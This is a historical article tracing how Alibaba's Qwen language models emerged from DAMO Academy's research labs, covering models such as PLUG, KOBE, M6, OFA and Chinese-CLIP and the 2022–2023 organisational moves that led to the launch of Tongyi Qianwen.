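# From DAMO Academy to Qwen: how Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen models came about

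## DAMO Academy's laboratories and the people in them, 2014 to 2022

Qwen is a family of large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how to continue or answer a user's text. It is made by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group. Alibaba Cloud launched the first model in April 2023 under the Chinese name Tongyi Qianwen. Much of the team behind it came from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, where they had worked on large models before ChatGPT made such systems famous at the end of 2022.

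### From iDST to DAMO Academy

Before it had DAMO, Alibaba set up an AI research institute in 2014 called the Institute of Data Science & Technologies, or iDST. Qi Yuan, a machine-learning researcher who had taught at Purdue University, co-founded it, according to SCAI's *Professor Qi Yuan (Alan)*, a biography on a Singapore government site that describes iDST as DAMO's predecessor. Qi's work in those years included Alibaba's first speech recognition system to use deep learning. Jin Rong left a tenured professorship at Michigan State University to run the institute. He oversaw image search in the app of Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, according to Pandaily's *Associate Dean of Alibaba’s DAMO Academy Leaves Job*.

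This research served e-commerce. Jin told Feng and Li (2017), in *AI Will Make Life Easier, Create More Opportunities*, that AI was used there for forecasting, steering online traffic, analysing video, and producing banner advertisements for the 11 November sales. Machines could now fit these advertisements to each shopper's taste. By July 2017 iDST had also become the core institute of a research project that Alibaba named NASA. Its lead scientist, Ren Xiaofeng, was recruiting worldwide and wanted people keen on practical problems, according to China Daily's *Alibaba hires top scientist to spearhead AI development* (2017).

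DAMO Academy followed on 11 October 2017. DAMO stands for Discovery, Adventure, Momentum and Outlook. Alibaba (2017) announced seven initial laboratories, in Beijing, Hangzhou, San Mateo, Bellevue, Moscow, Tel Aviv and Singapore, and named Jeff Zhang, the group's chief technology officer, to head the academy. Jin Rong later became an associate dean, responsible for machine intelligence.

The US$15 billion figure for which DAMO Academy's founding is usually remembered is a poor guide to what the academy itself had to spend. In its written announcement, Alibaba expected to invest more than that sum in research and development over three years, "with the setup of the Academy". TechNode (2017), however, quoted Jack Ma, Alibaba's chairman, as saying on stage that the US$15 billion was initial money to recruit talent, after which the academy should earn its own living. The written announcement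 reads most naturally as a forecast for the whole group, and its staffing figures support that reading. Alibaba already employed around 25,000 engineers and scientists, while the academy was looking for 100 researchers.

Ma's demand that the academy pay its way suited its head, Jeff Zhang, who wanted it to have a closer connection with Alibaba's core business. "We hope we don't turn this academy into a separate research institution," he told Sun (2017), in *Alibaba Aims to “Master the Laws” of AI*. The connection grew closer in November 2018, when Alibaba renamed its cloud business Alibaba Cloud Intelligence and put Zhang in charge, as TechNode (2018) reported. He headed both the research institute and the cloud company until a reshuffle in December 2022, when he kept DAMO but lost the cloud presidency, according to *Alibaba’s Wu Zeming Steps Into CTO Role* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news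 site.

So DAMO and Alibaba Cloud had the same head, and their work overlapped. DAMO's researchers trained models on Alibaba Cloud's machines, and the two units released products together. In November 2021, for instance, they jointly offered customers a service built on M6, DAMO's large multimodal model, as Huanqiu's *达摩院公布多模态大模型M6最新进展 参数已达到10万亿* (2021) reported.

### The Language Technology Lab, AliceMind and PLUG

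The Language Technology Lab was the DAMO laboratory whose subject was closest to what Qwen became. Si Luo headed it for its first years. In *Natural Language Intelligence*, a talk from about 2020, Si said the lab aimed to supply language technology to Alibaba's own businesses, make it available to the company's partners, and explore new methods. Si described the lab as two years old but counted competition wins from 2016 and 2017 among its results, so some of the team's work must predate the academy.

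Translation was its largest service. Alibaba sells across borders, so it needs to translate product titles, descriptions, reviews and messages to customers. Si said the service handled a billion calls a day from more than 70 businesses.

Huang Fei later succeeded Si. Pandaily's *Alibaba’s DAMO Academy Leaders Take Charge in AI Development*, from March 2023, describes Huang as a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who had worked at IBM and Facebook, and reports that Si had by then left Alibaba. Both had earlier helped write the paper on PALM, a text-generating model from 2020.

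The lab's models all rely on *pretraining*, which means training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to particular tasks. For example, the model might be given the sentence "the lamp gives a warm light" with the word "light" hidden. It guesses the missing word, is corrected, and repeats this across a huge collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the answers. *Fine-tuning* then adapts the model to a particular job using a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as product reviews marked as praise or complaint. Before pretraining, engineers typically had to collect and label data and build a separate model for each problem. Zhou Jingren, who headed the other DAMO laboratory important to this history, gave the example that a system for recognising faces did not transfer easily to recognising objects.

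Google's language model BERT made this two-step recipe popular, and the Language Technology Lab built its own variant, StructBERT. It also learns from the relative positions of words and the relations between sentences. Si reported that in March 2020 StructBERT took first place on GLUE, a widely used set of tests of language understanding.

BERT and its relatives read a text by turning it into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A small addition on top can then classify the text or pick out a name. The part that reads is called an *encoder*. To write, such a model also needs a *decoder*, which uses the encoder's output to produce new text word by word. PLUG, short for Pre-training for Language Understanding and Generation, joined the two for Chinese. Alibaba's *PLUG* describes two stages of training. The developers first trained a StructBERT encoder with 24 layers, a layer being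 one round of calculation. They then trained a PALM-type encoder-decoder, with 24 layers for reading and six for writing. One model could therefore be fine-tuned for tasks such as text classification, or write directly. The sample uses on Alibaba's page include passages of fiction, scientific prose and answers to common-sense questions.

PLUG had 27 billion *parameters*, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size. For example, a straight line that predicts a lamp's price from its height has two parameters, the slope and the starting point, and training adjusts both until the line fits known prices. At two bytes each, PLUG's parameters come to 54 gigabytes, which agrees with the download of about 55 gigabytes that Alibaba offered to people who applied for it.

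Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, date PLUG's release to 19 April 2021 and report that it set a new best result on CLUE, a Chinese counterpart of the GLUE benchmark. They also found that Alibaba had planned to train PLUG on 128 Nvidia A100 chips for 120 days but stopped after 35. They estimate that the training used 427 petaFLOP/s-days of computation (one such unit is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). That is roughly an eighth of the amount used for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model against which Chinese laboratories measured themselves, which received about 3,650.

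In November 2021 Huanqiu reported that DAMO had upgraded PLUG to two trillion parameters and that this made it the largest Chinese language model in the world. The article doesn't describe the larger version's design or give any test results. Alibaba's PLUG page lists only the model with 27 billion parameters, which is the version that outsiders could examine.

PLUG belonged to a collection called AliceMind. The name combines "Alibaba's Collection of Encoder-decoders" with MinD, for Machine Intelligence of DAMO. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates AliceMind's public code repository to 21 May 2021. The repository includes StructBERT and PALM. Alibaba also lists the language researchers' models for several languages at once, for tables, and for pictures combined with text, such as mPLUG, a relative of PLUG.

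### The Intelligent Computing Lab and the route through shopping

Zhou Jingren came to Alibaba from Microsoft in 2015. Zhou did research at iDST and then at DAMO, with spells on the business side at Taobao and at Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of an interview that the Chinese outlet LatePost published in April 2025. By November 2021 Zhou was head of DAMO's Intelligent Computing Lab, and by the end of 2022 deputy head of the academy.

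Zhou Jingren held many posts and was the laboratory's official leader, but Zhou Chang ran it in practice, according to a March 2023 report by Pandaily. Zhou Chang studied computer science at Fudan University, took a doctorate at Peking University in 2017 and joined Alibaba through campus recruitment, working first on recommendation systems and then on multimodal models. Yang Hongxia, another senior researcher in the group, shared responsibility for some of its papers with academics outside the company.

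Lin Junyang, later the technical lead of Qwen, was the most junior of the four and had the most unusual training. Lin took a first degree in English and then a master's in linguistics at Peking University, moving towards computing along the way. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) reports that Lin joined DAMO in 2019 as an algorithm engineer in the Intelligent Computing Lab, and the Yicai reporter Zhang (2026), in *Qwen AI Head Quits*, gives the same year. Lin may have started working with Alibaba a little before taking the job, because a paper from March 2019 lists Lin under both Peking University's School of Foreign Languages and Alibaba.

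*Towards Knowledge-Based Personalized Product Description Generation in E-commerce* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduced KOBE, a system that writes product descriptions. Lin was joint first author with Chen Qibin of Tsinghua University. Yang Hongxia was one of the two corresponding authors, and Zhou Jingren was also an author, so Lin, Yang and Zhou, three of the laboratory's main figures, were already working together.

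In their worked example, a shopper clicks on a Chinese-style resin lamp. Taobao's browsing and purchase records put this shopper in the category "housewife", and the chosen aspect of the lamp is its function. A plain text generator, given only the product's title, described the lamp's looks and style, which the authors thought better suited to younger buyers. KOBE produced a description of the lamp's function for the intended reader and mentioned that resin is transparent, a fact not in the title.

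It did this with an encoder-decoder of the Transformer type, the design behind nearly all later language models. Inside such a model every word is a list of numbers. KOBE turns the aspect and the user category into lists of the same kind, averages the two, and adds the result to every word of the title, so that the whole title carries a trace of who is reading and why. A second encoder reads relevant facts from CN-DBpedia, a Chinese knowledge base, and a further layer combines them with the title. Leaving those facts aside, the probability of a description *y* of *m* words, given the title *x* and the attributes *a*, is

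P(y | x, a) = P(y₁ | x, a) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, a) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x, a)

Each word depends on the title, the attributes and all the words before it. Today's language models generate text the same way, one piece at a time.

Taobao supplied 2,129,187 pairs of product information and descriptions that shop owners had written between November 2013 and December 2018. Most of the descriptions had too little feedback from shoppers to show who liked them, so the team trained a separate classifier on similar texts with more feedback and used its predictions as labels. KOBE then beat the best earlier method by 9.7 per cent on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's wording matches a human's but not whether shoppers buy the product. Alibaba used the system in "Guess You Like", the recommendations on the front page of Taobao's mobile app.

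KOBE did one job, using only a product's text and a rough idea of the shopper. The next step was to add images, and here Zhou Jingren's other post mattered. When LatePost asked why Alibaba had begun with multimodal models when OpenAI had made its breakthroughs in language, Zhou replied that at the time he was also responsible for search and recommendation at Taobao. He said his teams there had realised that understanding a product precisely meant combining its pictures, descriptions, reviews and clicks, because none of these was enough on its own.

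A *multimodal* model handles more than one kind of data. It can take the photograph of the lamp along with the words "Chinese-style resin lamp" and learn which parts of the picture the words describe. In its list of technology trends for 2023, DAMO Academy described such models as drawing knowledge from several kinds of data and representing it in one common form.

Zhou gave a second reason in the same interview, that an AI able to use tools or act in the physical world would need more than language. He was speaking in 2025, with a new Qwen model to present, so his account calls for some caution. Jin Rong's work on image search and KOBE, both from the period, are good evidence for the commercial reason. The larger ambition appears in the record in November 2021, when Zhou spoke of raising M6's cognition to nearly human level. That was two years after the date he gives for the start of the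 multimodal work.

The models that he dates to 2019 also used a design called *mixture-of-experts*. In an ordinary model, every parameter helps process every input, so doubling the model's size roughly doubles the computation needed for each answer. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, the "experts", and sends each piece of input through only a few of them. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a later Qwen model, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. The design suited a laboratory with big plans and a limited number of chips, and the Intelligent Computing Lab used it to expand M6 to a trillion parameters in 2021.

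## M6 and OFA, the large models built at DAMO, 2020 to 2022

The Intelligent Computing Lab's first very large model was M6, short for MultiModality-to-MultiModality Multitask Mega-transformer. Lin, Men and colleagues presented it in *M6* in March 2021, in sizes of up to 100 billion parameters. Over the next seven months the group scaled it to one trillion parameters and then ten trillion. In 2022 the group turned to much smaller models, OFA and Chinese-CLIP, and published their code and weights.

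### M6: pictures and words in one transformer

The team first needed more Chinese training data. The Chinese Wikipedia held 1.6 gigabytes of text, and the largest existing Chinese collection in the team's comparison had 100 gigabytes of text and no pictures. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes. The team therefore assembled M6-Corpus from encyclopedias, question-and-answer sites, forums, web pages and product listings. It contained 292 gigabytes of text and about 60.5 million pictures, which took up 1.9 terabytes. Ordinary web pages supplied 46 million of the pictures and e-commerce supplied 8 million, surprisingly few given the laboratory's history. Filters removed very short texts, spam, pornography and sentences with words related to "certain political issues".

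Earlier multimodal models usually ran an object detector over a picture and used the objects it found as input. The M6 team tried a detector on a million product pictures and found fewer than five objects in over 90 per cent of them, so they cut each picture into a grid of patches instead. An existing image network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and these lists are put in order like the words of a sentence. The words of the description become lists of the same length and are added to the sequence. M6 processes the whole sequence together, so in the resin lamp example it can use the patches that show the material when it processes the word "resin".

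M6 used one stack of layers for both reading and writing. Patches and input text could draw on one another in both directions, as in an encoder, while each word of the output could draw only on what came before it, as in a decoder. This let the team train the same parameters on four tasks:

- Text denoising. The team hid 15 per cent of a text, replacing each run of words with a single mask, and M6 rewrote the text in full. It had to work out how many words were missing as well as which ones.
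- Language modelling. M6 wrote a text word by word with no other input.
- Image captioning. M6 received only the patches and wrote the description.
- Image-based text denoising. M6 received the patches and a damaged description, and restored the description.

All four tasks produce text, so despite its name, M6 did not learn to produce pictures during pretraining. The team added that ability by fine-tuning. A separate network converted pictures into sequences of codes, M6 learned to generate such codes from a product title, and the separate network turned them back into a picture. The training data consisted of 1.8 million title and picture pairs, selected from more than 50 million on Taobao. The results included military-style camouflage high heels, which the team said did not exist in the real world.

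The smallest M6 had 327 million parameters. A 10-billion-parameter version was *dense*, the ordinary design without experts, and the 100-billion-parameter version was a mixture-of-experts trained on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. The mixture-of-experts reached a log perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better) of 2.297, and the dense model reached 2.253 in twice the time. The dense model had already trained on plain text, so the comparison may understate the advantage of the experts, and the team left a fairer test for later.

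A plain transformer answered 66.8 per cent of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 71.0 per cent for the smallest M6 and 74.7 per cent for the dense 10-billion-parameter model. People judged the answers on a random sample of 200, so these figures are rough. Annotators also scored captions for 100 Taobao products. The average score for faithfulness to the picture was 2.58 out of 5 for the plain transformer and 3.50 for the 10-billion-parameter model, while grammar hardly changed because it was already good. The smallest M6 matched product pictures to search phrases correctly 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent for InterBERT, a model the group had published in 2020.

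The largest models were not trained for long. The shorter version of *M6* that Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) presented in August at KDD, a data-mining conference, omits the 100-billion-parameter model. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 30 million samples because the team lacked hardware, whereas the smallest model was trained on the whole corpus at least once.

### M6-T: how a model picks its experts

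Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *M6-T*, took the mixture-of-experts design to a trillion parameters in May 2021. Most of their paper is about how a model should choose its experts. The choice happens separately in each layer and for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. It has four steps:

1. The token arrives as a list of 1,024 numbers, *x*. A small router multiplies the list by a table of trained weights and gets one score for each expert.
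2. The router turns the scores into probabilities and keeps the *k* highest.
3. Those *k* experts, each a small network, process the token separately.
4. The layer adds up the *k* results, weighting each by its probability *p*:

y = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + pₖEₖ(x)

The experts run on different chips, and one that receives too many tokens can delay all the others, so each expert processes only a limited number at a time. If 1,000 tokens were split evenly among ten experts, with one expert per token, each expert would get 100. The team set the limit a quarter higher, which would be 125 in this example. Tokens over the limit skip the experts in that layer and go straight to the next layer.

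Other laboratories had added a penalty in training that pushed the router to spread tokens evenly among experts. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty evened out the loads but left the model slightly worse, with a log perplexity of 2.694 against 2.645 without it. The number of experts per token mattered more. On captions for Taobao products, perplexity fell from 9.72 with one expert per token to 8.77 with two and 8.28 with four.

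Choosing several experts was slow because the router had to find the best one, then the second best, and so on. The team sped this up with *expert prototyping*, which divides the experts into *k* groups and gives each group its own router. Each router picks one expert, and all the choices happen at once. In a model with 10 billion parameters, using two groups instead of the ordinary choice of two experts lowered perplexity from 5.73 to 5.64 and the time per training step from 493 to 467 milliseconds. In a model with about 1.4 billion parameters, the ordinary choice did better under the same limit on tokens per expert, with a perplexity of 8.84 against 9.24. The method seems to have suited large models in particular.

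The trillion-parameter model ran on 480 Nvidia V100 chips, while comparable Google models had used 2,048 of Google's own TPU cores. Training was unstable until the team lowered the learning rate and made the starting weights ten times smaller. Yang and colleagues report that the version with expert groups learned about five times faster than one without. They trained it for only 30,000 steps because of limited resources and unreliable hardware, and do not say how many days this took. They report training curves for the trillion-parameter model but no results on practical tasks.

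The published dimensions of this model show why a total parameter count says little about the computation per word. It had 24 layers with 960 experts in each. An expert consists mainly of two tables of weights, one that expands the token's 1,024 numbers to 21,248 and one that shrinks them back:

- One expert: 2 × 1,024 × 21,248 ≈ 43.5 million parameters
- All experts: 43.5 million × 960 × 24 ≈ 1,003 billion
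- Experts that one token uses, at one per layer: 43.5 million × 24 ≈ 1.04 billion

So each token uses one in 960 of the expert parameters. The parts of the model that every token uses add only about 0.1 billion parameters. GPT-3 is dense and applies all of its 175 billion parameters to every token. This M6 had nearly six times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but did less than a hundredth of the computation per token. With two expert groups, the 1.04 billion expert parameters used per token would at most double. Different tokens go to different experts, so the parameters that one token skips still let the model store more, but it doesn't follow that M6 was six times as capable as GPT-3.

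### M6-10T: sharing parameters, then separating them

*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described the ten-trillion-parameter version of M6 in October 2021. Huanqiu also dates the model to October, and DAMO's public announcement to 8 November. Some web histories give an earlier date, but even the one-trillion-parameter model dates only from May 2021.

Memory was the main difficulty. At two bytes each, ten trillion parameters fill 20 terabytes, and training needs further space for every parameter's corrections. The team could move parameters out to the computers' ordinary memory and fetch them back when needed, but the constant copying made each training step very slow. They called their solution "Pseudo-to-Real". It works like this:

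1. The model has 48 layers with the same structure. In the first stage all 48 use a single shared set of parameters. The calculation is as long as in the full model, but the memory holds only one layer's worth, about 209 billion parameters. This fitted on 256 V100 chips with no copying, and a step took 14 seconds.
2. At intervals the team tries out the second stage for a short while, such as 30 minutes, and compares progress. Once separate layers learn faster than shared ones, it is time to switch.
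3. The team copies the shared parameters into each of the 48 layers. At that moment the large model behaves exactly like the small one.
4. Training continues on 512 chips with the layers separated, so each can now change in its own way. The model has its full ten trillion parameters, and a step takes about 180 seconds.

The run lasted around ten days and 15,000 steps. If those step times held throughout, the first stage accounted for about 11,000 steps and took less than two days, while the remaining 4,000 steps took eight days. A model trained without the shared stage completed only 1,300 steps in three days. The team also saved time by moving out only as many layers as necessary. In a trial with a 78-billion-parameter model on eight chips, moving out half the layers instead of all of them cut the step time from 89 to 45 seconds.

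Each layer of M6-10T had 10,240 experts in 80 groups, and a token could pass through up to 80 of them. By the same calculation as before, each token used at most 78 billion parameters, still less than 1 per cent of the total.

Lin and colleagues showed that the larger model predicted text better than the trillion-parameter version after the same number of training samples, but they left open whether this would help on practical tasks. In their smaller trials, training in two stages clearly saved time. With equal training time, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a perplexity of 23.6 on Wikipedia articles, against 26.8 for one trained in the usual way. But the trials also give reason to doubt that the larger model would do better on practical tasks. Even after longer training, the 1.4-billion-parameter model only reached a perplexity of 16.52, slightly below the 16.59 of an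 M6 with 350 million parameters, and the smaller model was better at summarising news.

DAMO was more confident in its announcement, calling the model usable and the largest pretrained AI model in the world. Pandaily's *Alibaba DAMO Academy Creates World’s Largest AI Pre-Training Model* repeats the company's claim that M6 used 1 per cent of GPT-3's energy at the same parameter scale. A mixture-of-experts model does little computation per parameter, so this difference mostly reflects the design. The energy savings were also attributed to the wrong model. Huanqiu attributes a cut of more than 80 per cent to the trillion-parameter version of May, while Alizila's *Why We Need Green Artificial Intelligence, Alibaba’s DAMO Academy Explains* attributes the 80 per cent to the ten-trillion-parameter version.

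According to Huanqiu, M6 served more than 40 applications inside Alibaba and handled over a hundred million calls a day. It designed clothes that went on sale on Taobao, wrote scripts for virtual presenters on Tmall, another Alibaba shopping site, and improved search on Taobao and Alipay. Huanqiu's report does not say which size of M6 was used.

### OFA: one format for many tasks

The group's next model, OFA ("One For All"), had fewer than one billion parameters, down from ten trillion. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) released it in February 2022 and presented it that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In a footnote to *OFA*, they call it the latest of "our M6 series", but the aim had changed from size to generality. Models at the time often needed an extra part for each new task, such as one to pick from a fixed list of answers or one to draw boxes around objects. OFA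 treats every task as *sequence-to-sequence*, meaning that it reads one row of symbols and writes another.

For this to work, a single vocabulary has to cover everything the model might write. OFA's has three kinds of entry. The first is ordinary word pieces. The second is image codes, each standing for a small square of a picture, so that a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 16 × 16 = 256 codes. The third is location tokens, which are coordinates rounded to whole numbers. Four of them mark a box around an object. An instruction in plain English tells the model which task it faces. With the lamp as the subject, the four main tasks look like this:

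| Task | What OFA reads | What OFA writes |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | The photograph and "What does the image describe?" | Words |
| Question answering | The photograph and "What colour is the lamp?" | Words |
| Object location | The photograph and "Which region does the text 'resin lamp' describe?" | Four location tokens |
| Image generation | "What is the complete image? caption: a resin lamp" | Image codes |

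The training goal is the same in every row. Given an input *x*, an instruction *s* and a correct output *y*, training reduces

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, s)

This is KOBE's 2019 formula with an instruction added. The calculation is the same whether the next symbol is a word, a coordinate or a piece of a picture.

The team trained OFA in five sizes, from 33 million to 930 million parameters, and used only public data so that others could repeat the work. The data included about 20 million pairs of images and text, 140 gigabytes of plain text and about 36 million pictures without captions. After fine-tuning, the largest OFA scored 82.0 on VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 900 million pairs, scored 80.4. OFA's captions scored 154.9 on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people, and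 the previous best was 145.5. In one test of finding an object from its description, OFA was right 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with the previous best of 90.4.

OFA was "unified" in that it used one architecture, one vocabulary and one training goal, but its headline scores come from copies that the team fine-tuned separately for each task. For VQAv2, they trained for another 40,000 steps and restricted the answers to the 3,129 most frequent ones. Image generation still needed a separate network to turn codes into pixels. The team started OFA's transformer from the weights of text models, using an existing model called BART for two of the sizes. Some training tasks also hurt performance on others. Learning to fill in missing parts of pictures made captions slightly worse, and learning to fill in missing text lowered image classification accuracy by a point.

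Without fine-tuning, OFA could attempt tasks it had not been trained on, such as giving the colour of a car inside a marked box. But it scored below 60 per cent on most tests that involved comparing two sentences. Wang and colleagues also found that slightly rewording an instruction could drastically change the result.

OFA's data was in English. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) adapted OpenAI's CLIP to Chinese in *Chinese CLIP*. CLIP places pictures and texts in a common space so that a search phrase can find a matching picture. Translating Chinese queries for the original CLIP worked poorly on pictures from Chinese shopping sites. The team trained five models of 77 to 958 million parameters on about 200 million Chinese picture-text pairs, mostly from public collections. They took the picture half from CLIP and the text half from existing Chinese language models. They first kept the picture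 half fixed while the text half learned to match captions to its output, then trained both. Without fine-tuning, the largest model ranked the right product picture first for 63 per cent of queries. It could not generate text, since CLIP models only compare pictures with texts.

### Authors, public code and the missing chat model

M6 was a DAMO model, although its preprint lists "Alibaba Group" and Tsinghua University without mentioning DAMO. The conference version gives "DAMO Academy, Alibaba Group" as the affiliation of its eight Alibaba authors, all of whom had also signed the preprint. In their review of the M6 series, *超大规模多模态预训练模型M6的关键技术突破及产业应用*, Lin, Zhou and Yang (2022) also credit DAMO with all the versions from ten billion to ten trillion parameters.

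| Paper | Date | Number of authors | First authors | Printed affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6, preprint | March 2021 | 25 | Lin Junyang, Men Rui, Yang An | Alibaba Group; Tsinghua University |
| M6-T | May 2021 | 15 | Yang An, Lin Junyang, Men Rui | Alibaba Group |
| M6, conference version | August 2021 | 9 | Lin Junyang, Men Rui, Yang An | DAMO Academy, Alibaba Group; Tsinghua University |
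| M6-10T | October 2021 | 12 | Lin Junyang, Yang An | Alibaba Group |
| OFA | February 2022 | 10 | Wang Peng | DAMO Academy, Alibaba Group |
| Chinese-CLIP | November 2022 | 7 | Yang An, Pan Junshu, Lin Junyang | DAMO Academy, Alibaba Group; Beihang University |

The three papers that list the company's staff only under "Alibaba Group" share six authors who had written Whale, Alibaba's in-house software for training models across many chips. None of the six appears on the papers that list "DAMO Academy". Perhaps the Whale engineers belonged to another part of Alibaba and the broader name covered everyone, but the papers don't give their unit.

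Lin Junyang, Yang An, Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren co-wrote every paper in the table. Men Rui co-wrote all but M6-10T, and Yang Hongxia all but Chinese-CLIP. Wang Peng, first author of OFA, had already worked on M6. Bai Jinze first appears on M6-10T and Bai Shuai on OFA. The Tsinghua authors, including Tang Jie, worked only on M6 itself. Pan Junshu of Beihang was an intern at DAMO.

These researchers had learned to clean terabytes of text and images and to keep a training run going on hundreds of chips. They had planned to limit access to M6-10T's weights, but they began to publish their models with OFA, putting its code and models on GitHub under the account OFA-Sys. They later added Chinese-CLIP to the same account.

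The team had not built a general chat model, though M6 came closest. Asked "What is the reason for studying abroad?", it answered as a former international student who had working-class parents and had graduated two years earlier. Lin and colleagues were pleased that the answer fooled their annotators. But M6 had been trained on text that included forum posts, and it continued the question as a forum user might, with an invented life story. None of these papers describes training a model on conversations or on people's judgements of which answers are helpful.

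## The move to Alibaba Cloud and the launch of Tongyi Qianwen, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022, DAMO Academy introduced the name Tongyi for a common base for its language, vision and multimodal models. Over the following months, Alibaba Cloud opened a platform for DAMO's models and made Zhou Jingren, who led the large-model work, its chief technology officer. In April 2023, it launched Tongyi Qianwen, its answer to ChatGPT. Sources give different dates for when DAMO's researchers followed Zhou to Alibaba Cloud.

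### The Tongyi brand and ModelScope

The Tongyi base closely resembled OFA, the Intelligent Computing Lab's model from earlier that year. According to the programming blogger Programmer DD, in *Alibaba’s New Multimodal ChatGPT Rival*, it too used a single encoder-decoder and the same sequence-to-sequence format for every task. An earlier version handled more than ten tasks, and the upgraded one handled over 30, including some that involved sound and movement. Programmer DD also reports gains of 2 to 10 per cent in more than 200 uses, from product search to the analysis of legal documents, but does not explain how they were measured. The blogger describes PLUG and AliceMind as earlier steps in the same research but does not list the models that carried the Tongyi name.

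Alibaba Cloud used the name "Tongyi" for different things at different times. In November 2022 it referred to a text-to-image model with five billion parameters. OFA was a separate product, with a new version that had six billion parameters. By April 2023 "Tongyi" referred to a "pretraining model framework" that included models for generating images and short videos from text. The name is therefore weak evidence of how Tongyi Qianwen worked, because a language model could carry it without using OFA's design or weights.

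Alibaba Cloud launched ModelScope, a website for sharing AI models, on 3 November 2022 at its annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou (Alibaba Cloud, 2022). It opened with more than 300 models DAMO had developed over the previous five years for images, language and audio, plus a few dozen from outside developers. Anyone could try the models online, download and fine-tune them, and run them on Alibaba Cloud or elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud stood to gain, since developers who used the free models still needed computers to run them.

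At first Alibaba presented ModelScope as DAMO's work. Alizila reported that the academy had unveiled it, and interviewed Zhou Jingren as a DAMO vice president about why the academy was building it. Tianchi, Alibaba's data-science competition site, also called it DAMO's platform. A year later, Alizila's anniversary *Q&A* presented ModelScope as Alibaba Cloud's, and Zhou spoke as the cloud company's chief technology officer. This looks more like a change of label than a transfer, because the two units had launched the platform together. Alibaba Cloud made the original announcement and described the launch as part of DAMO's efforts to make AI more accessible.

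The site had over 800 models in April 2023, over 2,300 that November, and more than 70,000 by mid-2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

### The reshuffle of 29 December 2022

Eight weeks after the ModelScope launch, Daniel Zhang, Alibaba's chairman and chief executive, became acting president of Alibaba Cloud and took charge of DingTalk, the group's workplace messaging and collaboration app. Jeff Zhang kept DAMO, along with the group's chip company and its work on connected devices. Zhou Jingren became chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud and remained deputy head of DAMO. Alizila reported that the changes took effect immediately.

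Reporters at the time attributed the reshuffle to the state of the cloud business. Wan (2022), in *Alibaba Reshuffles Senior Management of Cloud Services*, linked it to a service failure in Hong Kong that began on the morning of 18 December and lasted more than 15 hours. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reshuffles Cloud Business and DAMO Academy* described the failure as the longest in the platform's history and added that the unit's revenue growth had dropped to 4 per cent, its first single-digit figure. Alibaba called such changes an annual routine. None of these reports mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

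The appointment mattered for the language model because Zhou Jingren could now direct research at DAMO and decide what Alibaba Cloud would build from it, without waiting for any laboratory to move.

### When the researchers moved

Caixin Global dates the move to late 2022. It reports that Alibaba merged DAMO's language and vision teams into Alibaba Cloud, created Tongyi Lab and put Lin Junyang in charge of the Qwen project. But the date comes from an AI-generated digest published with the article, and the digest gets other dates wrong. Lin resigned in March 2026, but the digest gives March 2025 in one passage and early March 2024 in another.

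In March 2023, Pandaily, relaying the Chinese outlet Work Bonus, described a different arrangement in which three DAMO laboratories were developing large language models. These were Huang Fei's Language Technology Lab, Zhou Chang's Intelligent Computing Lab and Zhao Deli's Visual Intelligence Lab. Zhou Jingren led the project, and Pandaily identified him as associate dean of DAMO without mentioning his cloud post. DAMO was holding many meetings that month, as OpenAI released GPT-4 and the search company Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot.

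Pandaily's report is also second-hand, but it appeared less than four weeks before the launch and gives names and positions. Other evidence from the period agrees with it. Programmer DD, writing while Baidu was still testing Ernie Bot internally, called Alibaba's chatbot the DAMO Academy version of ChatGPT. Alizila's article on the December reshuffle, where news of a merger would be expected, mentions neither a merger nor Tongyi Lab.

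Both accounts could be partly right. Alibaba may have decided on the merger at the end of 2022 and carried it out during 2023, or the laboratories may have reported to the cloud company for a while under their old names. The digest mentions only language and vision teams, so it is unclear whether its account covers the Intelligent Computing Lab, where Lin and Zhou Chang worked. The people who built Tongyi Qianwen were probably still working in DAMO laboratories in March 2023, and the founding date of Tongyi Lab is unconfirmed.

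DAMO was losing other teams around this time. In March 2023 Alibaba announced that it would split into six business groups, each responsible for its own profits and losses. Later that year it moved DAMO's autonomous driving team to Cainiao, its logistics company. Qu, in *Alibaba transfers autonomous driving team at DAMO Academy to logistics arm*, cites a Chinese report that only some of the staff went to Cainiao and that the rest were laid off or moved elsewhere in the group. Qu, whose newspaper belongs to Alibaba, called the academy's fate uncertain. The language researchers' move fits the same pattern, in which Alibaba sent research with a commercial use to the business that would sell it.

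### The launch of 11 April 2023

Zhou Jingren presented Tongyi Qianwen (*Qianwen* means "a thousand questions") at an Alibaba Cloud summit on 11 April 2023. He called it a very large language model that could hold a conversation over several turns, write copy, reason, and work in more than one language, as 鍾 reported for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. Daniel Zhang then promised that every Alibaba product would use it, including Taobao, Alipay, the map service Amap and the video site Youku.

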